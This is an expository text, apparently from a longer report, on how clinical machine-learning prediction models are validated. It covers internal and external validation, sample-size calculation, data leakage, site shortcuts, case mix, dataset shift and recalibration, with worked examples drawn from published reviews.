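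Cross-validation and bootstrapping do not help much if researchers apply them to only part of model development. In the psychiatry review, researchers either kept all selection and tuning inside the validation loop or fixed the predictors beforehand for just 25 of 110 cross-validated models and nine of 38 bootstrapped ones. For the others, they probably chose predictors using data from patients on whom they later tested the models. By the reviewers' standard, only 35 of the 308 models had adequate internal validation.

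In *Systematic review identifies the design and methodological conduct of studies* (2022), Andaur Navarro and colleagues looked more closely at the methods of the 152 papers behind their finding of 87% at high risk of bias. Calibration measures were missing for 494 of the 522 models (94.6%). AUROCs ranged from 0.45, worse than chance, to a perfect 1.00. The reviewers list internal validation among the practices that most need improvement, and in their earlier *BMJ* paper they noted that developers often relied on a random split.

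The missing calibration results are a serious gap, because overfitting usually makes predicted risks too extreme, and the AUROC does not measure that. In the diabetes review, 57.7% of models were assessed for calibration in some way, but most of those models were ordinary logistic regressions. The assessments were also weak. One was the Brier score, which mixes calibration with discrimination. The higher figure is therefore not evidence that machine-learning researchers have improved.

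### How many patients a model needs

The traditional minimum of ten patients with the outcome for each predictor does not account for how common the outcome is or how informative the predictors are. For regression models, the statistician Richard Riley and his colleagues replaced it with a calculation based on four targets for the model. The sample must be large enough to estimate the average risk to within about five percentage points, keep the average error in individual risks small, limit overestimation of how much of the variation in the outcome the model explains, and keep the expected calibration slope in new patients at 0.9 or more. Researchers calculate the sample size needed for each target and use the largest.

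The slope is often the most demanding target. Its formula is

n = p / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)]

where p is the number of parameters the model estimates, S is the target slope and R² is the share of variation in the outcome that the model is expected to explain. One predictor can need several parameters, for instance when its effect on risk follows a curve.

The pneumonia model from the previous section has 25 predictors (one parameter each), and the death rate is 10%. At that rate, this kind of R² cannot exceed 0.48, and a cautious developer might expect 15% of the maximum, or 0.072. The formula then gives about 3,000 patients, of whom 300 would die, or 12 deaths per predictor. The other three targets need about 140, 640 and 1,000 patients. The study had 400. If the predictors were twice as informative, about 1,440 patients would be enough, with fewer than six deaths per predictor. The old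 rule can therefore give too few patients or too many.

These figures are a minimum for regression. Andaur Navarro and colleagues point out that random forests and neural networks usually need many more patients, and that there is no agreed formula for how many. Yet 82% of the papers in their review reported no sample size calculation.

Very small studies are still common. *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring* (Caragață, Hnatiuc and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 studies and found that 67% had fewer than 100 participants. If a study of 100 people sets aside 30 for testing and the model classifies 80% of them correctly, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 94%. Accuracies in the review ranged from 78% to 94%, so much of the variation between models tested in studies of that size could be due to chance.

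### Data leakage

Resampling and large samples do not prevent data leakage, in which a model receives information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. In imaging, the most common form is having the same patient in both the training and test sets. A brain scan consists of many slices, and neighbouring slices look much alike. If researchers divide the slices at random, the model can match a test slice to the same patient's training slices and repeat that patient's diagnosis, even if it has learned nothing about the disease.

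*Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which Yagis and colleagues trained neural networks on brain scans with randomly assigned labels, which left nothing real to learn. Accuracy was about 96% when they split the data by slice, but fell to 50%, as expected with random labels, when they split it by patient. The effect can be nearly as large in tissue slides. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites one experiment in which leakage inflated results by as much as 41 percentage points. It also cites a well-known lung cancer model whose performance collapsed once other researchers separated the training and test data by patient.

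The problem persists in public datasets. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) traced a popular set of brain-tumour images to its origin and found 3,064 slices from only 233 patients, about 13 each. One collection that reuses these images has an official test set of 1,600 images. The audit traced 201 of these to the original set, and for 192 of the 201 (95.5%), the training set contained another slice from the same patient. The other 1,399 cannot be checked this way. The amount of overlap alone does not show how much the scores are inflated. The brain-tumour study that cites Yagis compares splitting the same 3,064 images by patient with splitting them by image, but describes the comparison as imperfect because the two splits also change which images the model learns from.

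Blood-cell images may have the same problem. Entries in a 2019 competition to detect leukaemia from these images got modest scores, while later papers that split the data by image reported nearly perfect ones. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) suggests that part of the difference arises because the same patients' images were in both the training and test sets.

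Preprocessing before the split is a less visible leak. Suppose researchers have 50 patients and 5,000 random measurements unrelated to the disease. They pick the 100 measurements that best match the diagnosis in all 50 patients, then cross-validate a model that uses those 100. The model will look almost perfect. The measurements match the diagnosis by luck, even in the test patients, because those patients' data were used to select them. Filling in missing values from the whole dataset leaks information in a milder way. Duplicating the records of patients with a rare outcome before splitting is worse, since copies of one patient can end up in both the training and test sets. Splitting the data first and working out every later step from the training patients alone prevents all of these leaks.

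Testing on held-out data cannot reveal that a predictor was recorded after the outcome, however the data are split. A model meant to warn of sepsis, for example, might use antibiotic orders that doctors wrote because they had already diagnosed it. The orders are in both the training and test records, so the model does well in any internal test but fails in practice, where the warning has to come before the order. Someone has to check when each item entered the record. In the *BMJ* review, 77% of models used only predictors available at the time of prediction, 3% clearly did not, and the papers gave too little information to judge the other 20%.

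Test data can also leak through a language model's prompt, because developers often include a few solved examples in it. *Prompting is not enough* (2026) audited a project that used language models to rate how far doctors shared decisions with families in 21 recordings from 19 children. For three recordings, the examples in the prompt included another recording of the same child. The team also trained a second model on the language model's stored ratings. For three of the 19 children, some of those ratings came from prompts that contained the child's own labelled example, even though the child was supposed to be held out. The audit does not estimate how much either problem changed the scores.

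The best-known survey of leakage, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), found it in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan's online list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Leakage is therefore widespread, but these totals can't show what share of papers it affects, because the list includes only papers in which someone looked for errors and found them.

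*Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) reports that reviewers could rule out all potential sources of leakage in only 27% of 45 surgical AI papers. Another 27% mishandled hierarchies in the data, such as many images from one patient, and 18% had no test set. Among 43 papers, 47% had clearly kept the test set untouched, and the reviewers could not tell for another 37%. Since the reviewers counted potential sources of leakage, the share of papers with badly inflated scores may be smaller.

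### When separating patients is not enough

A model can also score well by using a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the diagnosis in the dataset but has nothing to do with the disease. If most of the sick patients had their X-rays on one machine, the model can pick them out by the marks that machine leaves on the image. Tissue slides carry similar traces of the hospital that prepared them, and the audit of slide benchmarks reports that current large pathology models still pick these up. Researchers disagree on whether shortcuts count as leakage, but both inflate the score on an internal test.

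*When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (Sifat, Akter and colleagues, October 2026) shows how a careful internal test can miss a shortcut. The study used 159 measurements of how people walked across a pressure-sensitive mat to tell 65 people with Parkinson's disease from 68 without it. The researchers never put the same person's data in both the training and test sets of a split, did all preprocessing on training data, and ran nested cross-validation 20 times. The AUROC was 0.882, which most papers would report as a success.

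The trouble was where the participants came from.

| Site | With Parkinson's | Without |
|---|---|---|
| JHOC | 49 | 0 |
| Bayview | 0 | 49 |
| VA-Seattle | 16 | 19 |

A model given only the site, and no walking measurements, had an AUROC of 0.955. It scored this high because the site alone correctly ranks all but 304 of the 65 × 68 = 4,420 possible pairs of a person with Parkinson's and a person without it. In those 304 pairs, both people came from Seattle. Adding the walking measurements to site, age and sex did not improve the AUROC. The measurements also predicted which site a person came from among people with the same diagnosis, so the walking model could have been detecting sites. Part of what it detected may have been age, since the Bayview group averaged 79 years and the JHOC group 66.

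Within Seattle, the only site with both groups, the AUROC was 0.668. A model built on the other two sites and tested in Seattle scored 0.576. With 35 people, the 95% confidence intervals are very wide (0.477 to 0.836 and 0.375 to 0.770), so the data cannot show whether walking patterns contain useful information about Parkinson's. Leaving out one site at a time, a common check in studies with several sites, was impossible because two of the three sites had only one group.

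Sifat and colleagues advise researchers to tabulate diagnoses by site first, and to test a model given only the site alongside the clinical model. Both checks take minutes, but they require a record of the site. An unrecorded change of scanner or clinic could distort the results in the same way without being noticed.

### How far a good internal result reaches

A sound internal test shows whether a model's predictions hold up for other patients from the same source, recorded in the same way over the same period. It also measures optimism, the amount by which performance on the training data overstates performance on new patients from that source. A poor result is especially useful because there is little reason to pay for a test at another hospital if the AUROC, corrected for optimism, is 0.55, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

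A good result is harder to interpret than a poor one, because the test patients share the dataset's peculiarities. If the hospital's doctors systematically missed early cases, the model scores higher by missing them too. If the researchers left out patients with incomplete records, the score does not measure how the model performs on such patients. The test also does not measure how the model will perform after a change in treatment or at another hospital, where performance often falls.

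Researchers disagree about whether a new model should therefore have to pass an external test before publication. Andaur Navarro and colleagues suggested in 2021 that journals might ask for one, to set a minimum standard. Three years later, Collins and colleagues called that policy outdated and misinformed, although five people, including Collins and Riley, co-wrote both papers. Collins and colleagues argue that the policy encourages token tests on whatever data is available, and that a model built on a large, representative dataset with proper internal validation may not need an external test straight away. That seems right for a model built on a national database of primary-care records. But most of the studies in these reviews are far smaller, and for data like the Parkinson's set, where the site alone nearly predicts the diagnosis, only a test on new participants could show whether the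 model works.

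## Testing on data from other hospitals

In an external validation, researchers apply a finished model to patients from a source that was not used to build it. They keep every weight and setting unchanged, match the new hospital's records to the model's inputs, calculate a prediction for each patient and compare the predictions with what happened. If they refit the model to the new data, they create a new model and leave the original untested.

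### Place, time and setting

Geographic validation uses patients from another hospital, region or country, so it tests whether a model works with different equipment, record-keeping and doctors. Temporal validation uses later patients from the same hospital, where the scanners and most of the staff may be the same but the treatments and the kinds of patients may have changed. Setting-based validation uses patients from a different level of care, for example people visiting their general practitioner when the model was developed on hospital inpatients. This is often the most demanding type of validation, because the patients are less ill and doctors order fewer of the medical tests that supply the model's inputs.

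Researchers with data from several hospitals can also leave out one hospital at a time, build the model on the others and test it on the one they left out. Five hospitals give five external results, and the spread between them shows how much performance varies from hospital to hospital, but each result comes from a slightly different model. If the hospitals share a protocol for collecting data, a hospital outside the group would be a harder test.

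Developers usually run external tests themselves. A 2026 review of 287 cancer prediction studies from June and July 2023 found that 89 (31%) included an external validation. In 78 of those 89, the researchers tested a model they had developed in the same paper, so they chose the test data for their own model and could have left out a dataset on which it performed poorly. Only three of the 287 studies tested an existing model without also building one.

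### How many patients the test needs

Researchers have traditionally aimed for at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. The table shows what they can establish with different sample sizes if 10% of patients die, the model's true AUROC is 0.80 and its average predicted risk is exactly right.

| Patients | Deaths | 95% interval for AUROC | 95% interval for observed/expected ratio |
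|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 0.68 to 0.92 | 0.66 to 1.52 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.83 to 1.20 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.90 to 1.11 |

With 200 patients, a model that works as well as ever could easily appear to have lost 0.10 in AUROC. Even 1,000 patients, enough to meet the traditional minimum, give an interval 0.10 wide, which is too wide to confirm a fall of 0.04 or 0.05. Statisticians now recommend that researchers decide how narrow the intervals should be for the AUROC, the calibration slope, the observed/expected ratio and net benefit, calculate how many patients each requires, and use the largest number. The calibration slope often requires the most patients. Only one of the 89 cancer studies reported such a calculation.

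### Intensive-care models at new hospitals

The most detailed recent evidence on how models perform at other hospitals comes from intensive care. In *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of machine-learning models that use routine records to warn of death, sepsis, kidney injury or another acute event up to seven days ahead. They screened 5,016 titles and abstracts, read 782 papers in full and included 572 studies, all published before mid-December 2023. Only 84 of these studies (14.7%) tested a model on data from a hospital that had contributed nothing to the development data. The review did not count tests on later patients from the same hospital.

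External validation is becoming more common. The share of studies with an external test rose from 2 of 28 in 2018 to 32 of 134 (23.9%) in 2022, although the abstract of the paper reporting these figures dates the second one to 2023. A 2019 review of intensive-care models had put the share at 7%.

Of the 84 studies, 82 reported AUROCs. On average, the AUROC was 0.037 lower at the new hospital than in internal validation (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052). For a model with an internal AUROC of 0.85, this drop is about 11% of its advantage over chance, close to the median loss that Venema and colleagues found for cardiovascular models at high risk of bias. Changes ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. The AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%.

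If nearly half the models lost more than 0.05, the median loss must be close to 0.05, which is larger than the pooled average of 0.037. The statistical method probably explains the difference, since it gives more weight to large samples and limits the influence of extreme results. The median might therefore better describe the loss for a typical published model.

Part of the fall would have happened without a change of hospital. When a paper compared several algorithms, Rockenschaub and colleagues recorded the one that did best in internal validation. That algorithm usually did best partly by luck, which would not recur with new patients. For example, the best of the 20 guessing classifiers in the previous section would drop from about 59% to 50% on new cases from the same hospital. The review therefore overstates the loss from moving a model, but nobody can calculate by how much from the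 published figures.

The reviewers also did not assess risk of bias, so the review cannot show whether carefully built models lost less than careless ones. Some of the internal scores were probably too high because of leakage or poor internal validation. On the other hand, the 488 models without an external test might lose more than 0.037, because researchers who plan such a test may take more care to build a model that will pass it.

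The AUROC can also understate how much worse a model performs at another hospital. Rockenschaub and colleagues describe a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, in which the models' AUROCs fell only slightly at a new hospital. The organisers also scored the models on whether their warnings came at a useful time, between 12 hours before the onset of sepsis and three hours after it. By that measure, using the models at the new hospital was worse than making no predictions.

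### The same few datasets

Of the 84 externally validated studies, 70 (83.3%) used MIMIC or eICU, and 36 used no other data. Both are public US datasets, MIMIC from a single hospital and eICU from many. Some developers built a model on one dataset and tested it on the other. Such a test is external by any definition, but it provides little evidence of how well the model would work at a hospital in Germany or Japan.

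Heavy reuse of one dataset can also lead a whole field to overfit, even if each team tests its own model properly. MIMIC appears in 344 of the 572 studies, so many teams have tried many methods on the same records, and methods that happen to suit those records are more likely to be published.

Research outside intensive care also relies on public datasets. *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression* covers 16 studies, 11 of which used the same public dataset, Depresjon. Public data is cheap and lets other researchers check the results, whereas privacy rules and incompatible record systems slow access to data from a new hospital. Rockenschaub and colleagues advise against choosing a test dataset only because it is easy to obtain.

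### Earlier results from radiology

Two reviews from 2022 had already found falls in performance among models that read scans. Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, compared internal and external results for 86 algorithms published between 2015 and April 2021. Performance fell for 70 of them (81%). It fell by at least 0.05 for 42 (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). None of the study features they examined was associated with the size of the fall. Yu and colleagues also advise caution when an algorithm does better on external data, because leakage or an unrepresentative dataset may be the reason.

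Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, reviewed 535 deep-learning papers from 2015 to 2019. Of these, 169 used external validation, 60 of them with public data. In the 77 studies that allowed a direct comparison, performance fell by 6% on average, and results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% drop. The 6% can't be compared with the 0.037 from intensive care, because many radiology papers scored how well a program outlined an organ or tumour instead of reporting an AUROC. Kelly and colleagues suspected publication bias, since 60 of the 77 studies reported a drop of 10% or less.

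### Why the rates are not comparable

Reviews from 2025 and 2026 give very different figures for how often researchers test models externally. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) found external tests in 8% of studies, and *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found them in 31%. The rates for kidney failure (*From assistant to collaborator*) and for mental-health monitoring with wearable devices (Caragață and colleagues) lie in between. The reviewers were counting different things, so these figures don't show that lupus researchers are more careful than Parkinson's researchers.

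| Field | Studies with external validation | What the reviewers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 20 of 264 (8%) | A different cohort, site or dataset |
| Intensive care | 84 of 572 (15%) | A different hospital |
| Mental health (wearables) | 23% of 71 | "Independent cohorts", with no definition in the methods section |
| Kidney failure | 22 of 83 (27%) | A different site, a public benchmark, or data collected separately in another period, even at the same site |
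| Lupus | 9 of 29 (31%) | "Out-of-sample", multicentre or temporally separated cohorts |
| Cancer | 89 of 287 (31%) | Any data not used in development, including splits by date or place |

A test on later patients from the same hospital could count as external in the lupus and cancer reviews, and in the kidney-failure review if researchers had collected the data separately, but not in the intensive-care review. In the cancer review, 32 of the 89 external validations came from dividing one dataset by date or place. Excluding them would lower the rate of external validation from 31% to 20% (57 of 287). The intensive-care reviewers might have accepted some of the splits by place, so a comparable figure would be between 20% and 31%.

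A review can define external validation clearly and still count studies inconsistently. For two of the 22 kidney-failure studies, the review's table lists k-fold cross-validation, which is an internal test, as the only method of external validation. One of these studies built a model of pneumonia risk after a kidney transplant, using data from 146 patients. The review presents the model's AUROC of 0.94 as the strongest externally validated result for predicting risks in transplant patients. The original paper may contain a real external test that the table omits, but readers cannot tell from the review. Pinto Neto and Pinho were more open about borderline cases. They had doubts about two studies that left out one group or language at a time, and report that a stricter reading would reduce their count from 20 to 18.

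The reviewers also started from different pools of papers. Wang and colleagues needed counts of true and false positives and negatives, so they excluded papers from which they couldn't work these out. Pinto Neto and Pinho could not read all 2,046 papers that passed their screening, so they chose the most cited ones within each type of data, such as voice recordings or brain scans. Because of these differences, the table can't be used to rank the fields. It does support the weaker conclusion that most models in all six fields had no external test by any of these definitions.

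The results of the tests are also hard to compare. Of the 20 externally tested Parkinson's models, ten allowed a direct comparison with internal results, and performance was lower in the external test for eight of those ten. For lupus, Wang and colleagues found an average sensitivity of 92% across the 20 studies with only internal validation and 90% across the nine with external validation. These averages come from different models in different studies, so the gap of two percentage points does not show how much any model lost.

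The prediction interval for the lupus models is more informative than the confidence interval because it shows where the result of a new, similar study would probably fall, not just how precisely reviewers know the average. For sensitivity in the externally validated studies, the 95% prediction interval ran from 32% to 99%. A hospital that adopted one of these models could find that it detects nearly every case or misses about two-thirds of them.

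### What the papers leave out

The cancer review also examined how completely researchers described the 89 external validations. They usually reported the study design and the patients' characteristics, but often omitted details that readers need to interpret the results.

| Item | Share of the 89 studies |
|---|---|
| Full definition of the outcome | 64% |
| Full definition of the predictors | 46% |
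| Explanation of how predictions were calculated in the new data | 25% |
| Confidence intervals for performance | 58% |
| Calibration | 64% |
| Clinical utility, such as net benefit | 37% |
| Shared code | 4.5% |

The 25% figure is perhaps the most worrying. Unless researchers explain how they calculated the predictions, readers can't be sure whether the researchers tested the original model or refitted it to the new patients. Incomplete definitions of predictors cause a related problem, because staff at another hospital can't supply the right inputs without knowing exactly what the developers measured.

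In 31 of the 89 studies, the patients came from clusters, such as different hospitals, but the researchers all reported only average performance and did not examine whether it differed between centres or subgroups. The reviewers suspect that some researchers treat external validation as a procedural step, since many papers did not clearly state the purpose of the test. The 64% figure for calibration covers every kind of prediction model, not only machine learning.

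### Why performance changes

Overfitting explains some of the loss in performance, particularly when the internal test was weak. A sound internal validation should already have corrected most of the overestimate from overfitting, so any further loss at a new hospital needs another explanation. The patients there may be different, staff may measure or record things differently, or the same symptoms may lead to different outcomes because doctors treat them differently.

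Hospitals can differ in subtle ways, such as in which patients they test. For example, hospital A might measure lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, in every intensive-care patient, while doctors at hospital B order the test only when they suspect sepsis. A missing lactate value at hospital B probably means that the doctors did not suspect sepsis, and a model built there may learn to treat it as a sign of lower risk. At hospital A, a missing value might only mean that someone lost the sample. How developers fill in missing values therefore matters. In 40 of the 84 intensive-care studies, they used simple rules such as repeating the last value or entering zero, and in another 22 they did not report their method.

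Hospitals may also define the outcome differently. A diagnosis of sepsis or kidney injury depends on which tests doctors order and which criteria they apply, whereas death is defined the same way everywhere. If definitions caused much of the fall in performance, it should be smaller for models that predict death. Rockenschaub and colleagues checked this and found almost no difference (−0.003, with a 95% credible interval from −0.025 to 0.019). This is some evidence against definitions as the main cause, although the interval includes differences of about 0.02.

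Case mix can lower the AUROC even when every prediction is correct. The first section described 1,000 imaginary patients: 700 with a risk of 1%, 200 with a risk of 12% and 100 with a risk of 40%. A model that gave each of them the correct risk had an AUROC of 0.87. A referral hospital using the same model would receive only the other 300 patients, because general practitioners do not refer the 700 at low risk. The risks of those 300 would be unchanged, and the model would still predict them correctly.

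Of these 300 patients, 64 will have the event (24 of those at 12% risk and 40 of those at 40%) and 236 will not. That gives 64 × 236 = 15,104 pairs of a patient with the event and a patient without it. The patient with the event has the higher predicted risk in 7,040 pairs and the lower one in 1,440. The other 6,624 pairs are ties, which each count as half. The AUROC is therefore (7,040 + 3,312)/15,104, or 0.69.

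The AUROC has dropped by 0.18, even though calibration is perfect at both hospitals and no one could rank the patients better with the same information. It dropped because the easy comparisons, between people at very low risk and people at high risk, are gone. Removing the 200 patients at 12% risk from the original group would instead raise its AUROC to 0.89. For the same reason, a test on severe cases and healthy volunteers makes a model look better than it would in a clinic.

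Analysts can separate case mix from real failure by calculating the AUROC that the model would have on the new patients if all its predicted risks were correct. At the referral hospital, this is 0.69, the same as the observed value, so case mix explains the whole fall. Had the observed AUROC been 0.62, the remaining 0.07 of the fall would point to faulty predictions. Rockenschaub and colleagues also suggest building a fresh model on the new hospital's data, because its performance gives a rough upper limit on what any model could achieve there.

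### A test of the case-mix explanation

Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, tried to separate these causes using data from 10,693 patients who had received a new heart valve through a catheter at five Dutch hospitals. The model predicted each patient's risk of dying within 30 days, and 3.3% of the patients did. The team left out one hospital at a time, built a logistic regression on 80% of the patients from the other four, and used the remaining 20% for internal validation. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counting death as 1 and survival as 0.

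For four of the five hospitals, the external result was worse than the internal one. The team then reweighted the patients at the external hospital so that, as a group, they resembled the development patients. The gap shrank or vanished at three of the four, which suggests that it came mostly from differences between the patients. A larger gap remained at Hospital 5. That hospital had the lowest death rate of the five (2.7%), and a low death rate by itself tends to improve a Brier score, so case mix is unlikely to explain the poor result.

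The team also measured how unusual each patient was. They used the development data to train an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress patients' records and then reconstruct them. Its reconstruction error is larger for patients unlike those it learned from, so they used that error to score unusualness. At all five hospitals, the model's predictions were markedly worse for unusual patients. At Hospital 4, prediction error rose gradually with unusualness and then jumped in the most unusual tenth of patients. Some of this difference may arise only because unusual patients die more often, which raises the Brier score even when the predicted risks are right.

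The study covers one procedure in one country, and reweighting can only adjust for characteristics that appear in the records. The researchers also had to choose where to divide usual from unusual patients, because there is no natural boundary. Still, the study shows that the usual interpretation of an external test, that a worse score means a worse model, would have been misleading for three of the five hospitals.

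### Wide or targeted validation

Given the result from Hospital 4, whether the model passed the test depends on where someone wants to use it. The other four hospitals could still use it, as long as software flagged very unusual patients and withheld predictions for them. At Hospital 4, such patients make up a substantial share of those the model would serve, so its doctors would need an adapted version.

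In 2022, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues proposed "targeted validation", which means testing a model in the population and setting where people intend to use it. On this view, a model's performance in American intensive care is no reason to adopt or reject it for Dutch heart clinics. By the same reasoning, a hospital that builds a model only for its own patients may learn more from a careful internal test, followed by a test on its later patients, than from a test on another hospital's patients.

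Other researchers put more weight on testing at a variety of hospitals. Rockenschaub and colleagues argue that developers rarely build a model for only one hospital, so researchers should judge it by its accuracy across the range of hospitals that might use it. Pinto Neto and Pinho also call for validation at several sites. Developers often cannot know who will adopt their model, and a test at a very different hospital can reveal that the model relies on local record-keeping habits. Results from ten hospitals also show how much performance varies between them.

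The two positions overlap. Rockenschaub and colleagues say that a model meant for Germany needs testing in a range of German hospitals, and that later failure in a poorer country would not negate its success in Germany. A product marketed to hundreds of hospitals has a wide intended setting, so targeted validation also requires a wide test. The positions differ on what to do when developers have not said where they expect people to use the model. Asking developers to say so before they choose the test data seems better than asking for as many datasets as possible, because the latter usually leads to another test on MIMIC.

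Si and colleagues describe a dilemma between making a model work acceptably everywhere and making it work very well in one place, and they warn that achieving both may be extremely difficult. A hospital can often improve a model by recalibrating it to local patients, but each recalibrated version then needs its own test.

Si and colleagues conclude that no tool can ever count as "fully validated", because populations and care keep changing and researchers have to repeat the tests. A hospital can still decide whether to use a model without proof that it works everywhere and forever, but it needs recent evidence from patients like its own and a plan to check again. The Epic sepsis model shows the danger of adopting a model without such evidence, since many US hospitals were already using it when independent researchers found that it performed much worse than expected.

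Repeating the test becomes harder once doctors use the model. If they act on a correct warning and prevent the event, the record shows a high predicted risk and a patient who stayed well, which looks the same as a false alarm.

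## Dataset shift and models already in use

Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Moving a model to another hospital usually causes some shift, which is one reason AUROCs tend to fall there. Shift also occurs when a model stays in one place, because patients, treatments and record-keeping change. Whether a hospital can correct for a shift depends on what has changed.

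### Types of shift

*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard types of dataset shift, using X for a patient's characteristics and Y for the outcome.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Patients' characteristics, P(X) | Risk for a patient with given characteristics, P(Y given X) | A model built on younger patients meets an older population |
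| Label shift | How common the outcome is, P(Y) | How patients with and without it look, P(X given Y) | A disease is rarer at the new hospital but causes the same symptoms |
| Concept shift | Risk for a patient with given characteristics, P(Y given X) | Patients' characteristics, P(X) | A new treatment lowers the death rate among patients who look the same on admission |

Label shift also changes the risk associated with a given set of symptoms, since a cough and fever are less likely to mean tuberculosis in a town where few people have it. A formula can derive the new risks from the old ones under label shift, but working them out under concept shift requires new outcome data.

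Measurements and definitions can also shift. A new scanner can make the same disease look different. The Sepsis-3 criteria of 2016 changed which patients count as having sepsis by replacing signs of inflammation with signs of organ dysfunction. Butler and colleagues point out that in healthcare several things usually change at once. COVID-19 changed who came to hospital, and it had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so records listed early cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress.

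### Recalibration

The simplest correction replaces each predicted risk, p_old, with a new one:

logit(p_new) = a + b × logit(p_old)

Here logit(p) is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A negative value of a lowers every patient's predicted risk, and a value of b below 1 makes the predictions less extreme. Analysts usually estimate a and b from recent local patients with known outcomes, using the same regression that gives the calibration slope.

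For a pure label shift, a and b can be calculated from the change in prevalence. Suppose the prevalence of a disease falls from 20% to 10% and nothing else changes. The odds of disease before examination fall from 1/4 to 1/9. A patient's symptoms and test results multiply those odds by the same factor as before, because sick and healthy patients look as they always did. Every patient's odds are therefore 4/9 of what the model gives. The natural log of 4/9 is −0.81, so a is −0.81 and b is 1. A predicted risk of 50% means odds of 1, which become 4/9, or a risk of 31%. A predicted 80% becomes 64%, and a predicted 20% becomes 10%.

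The test from the first section had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. At a prevalence of 20%, 69% of the patients it flagged had the disease, which is odds of 9/4. At a prevalence of 10%, multiplying those odds by 4/9 gives odds of 1, or 50%. Counting patients gives the same answer. If 100 of 1,000 people are ill, the test flags 90 of them and 90 of the 900 healthy people.

The same correction makes predictions worse if prevalence fell for a different reason. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are old and have a 30% risk, and half are young and have a 10% risk, so the average is 20%. If the older patients start going elsewhere, prevalence drops to 10%. This is a covariate shift, and a model that includes age still predicts the correct risk for the young patients who remain. Applying a = −0.81 would cut their predicted risk from 10% to about 5%, half the true figure.

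### Detecting shift

Before adopting a model, a hospital can run it on its own past patients, whose outcomes it already knows. Covariate shift is visible in the inputs alone, such as patients' ages, test results and the number of missing values. To recognise label shift, analysts also need to compare the average prediction with the event rate. When the older patients left in the example above, both fell to 10%. With the 90% test, the average prediction falls only to about 15% when prevalence drops to 10%, so the observed/expected ratio is 0.68. Concept shift may not be visible in the inputs, so analysts find it by checking calibration among patients with similar characteristics, such as the same age and diagnosis.

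Once a model is running, staff can check its inputs and alerts daily. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts from a widely used sepsis model jumped across four health systems at the start of the pandemic, even though cancelled operations had reduced the number of patients. A jump like that shows that something has changed, but not whether the alerts are wrong. In this case, the remaining patients may have been much sicker.

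Checking whether a model's predictions are still accurate requires outcomes, which take time to arrive and accumulate. Suppose a model predicts death within 30 days for 100 patients a month, with an average risk of 10%, and the true rate rises to 15%. Analysts might use a control chart, a method from manufacturing that typically raises an alarm when a count is more than three standard deviations from the expected number. In one month they expect 10 deaths, with a standard deviation of 3, so 15 deaths is within the limits. Over four months they expect 40 deaths and the upper limit is 58, so the new rate, which produces 60 deaths on average, would typically raise an alarm. The last patients also need 30 days of follow-up, so the alarm would come after about five months. For a ten-year risk score such as QRISK3, the full check takes more than a decade.

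*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking how well a model predicts an earlier outcome as a warning sign, for example how well a model of 30-day survival predicts survival to day five. This gives results sooner but leaves fewer deaths to count, and it could mislead if a new treatment delays deaths without preventing them.

### A blood-pressure model that recalibration could not repair

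Azam and Singh (2025), in *When Validation Fails*, built a model that estimates a patient's average blood pressure during an intensive-care stay from other measurements in the record. They developed it on 7,167 patients in MIMIC-III and tested it on 1,060 in eICU. They scored it by R², the share of the variation in blood pressure that the predictions explain. An R² of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the average for every patient, and a negative value is worse than that.

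For systolic pressure, R² was 0.248 in MIMIC and −0.024 in eICU. Six of the 22 predictors were not available in eICU, so the researchers filled them in with typical MIMIC values. To check whether this caused the drop, they built a second model with only the 16 predictors that both datasets record. It did no better, with an R² of 0.214 in MIMIC and −0.115 in eICU.

They then tried to correct the second model. Because blood pressure is a quantity and not a probability, they fitted a straight line without the logit: new prediction = α + β × old prediction. R² rose from −0.170 to 0.024, leaving almost 98% of the variation unexplained. A more flexible curve gave an R² of 0.016.

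A straight line can correct predictions that are all too high or too spread out, but not predictions that put patients in the wrong order. If the line is fitted to the test patients, R² is the square of the correlation between predicted and actual values, so an R² of 0.024 would mean a correlation of only about 0.15. The correlation in MIMIC was about 0.46. The logit formula has the same limitation, because it leaves the ranking unchanged as long as b is positive.

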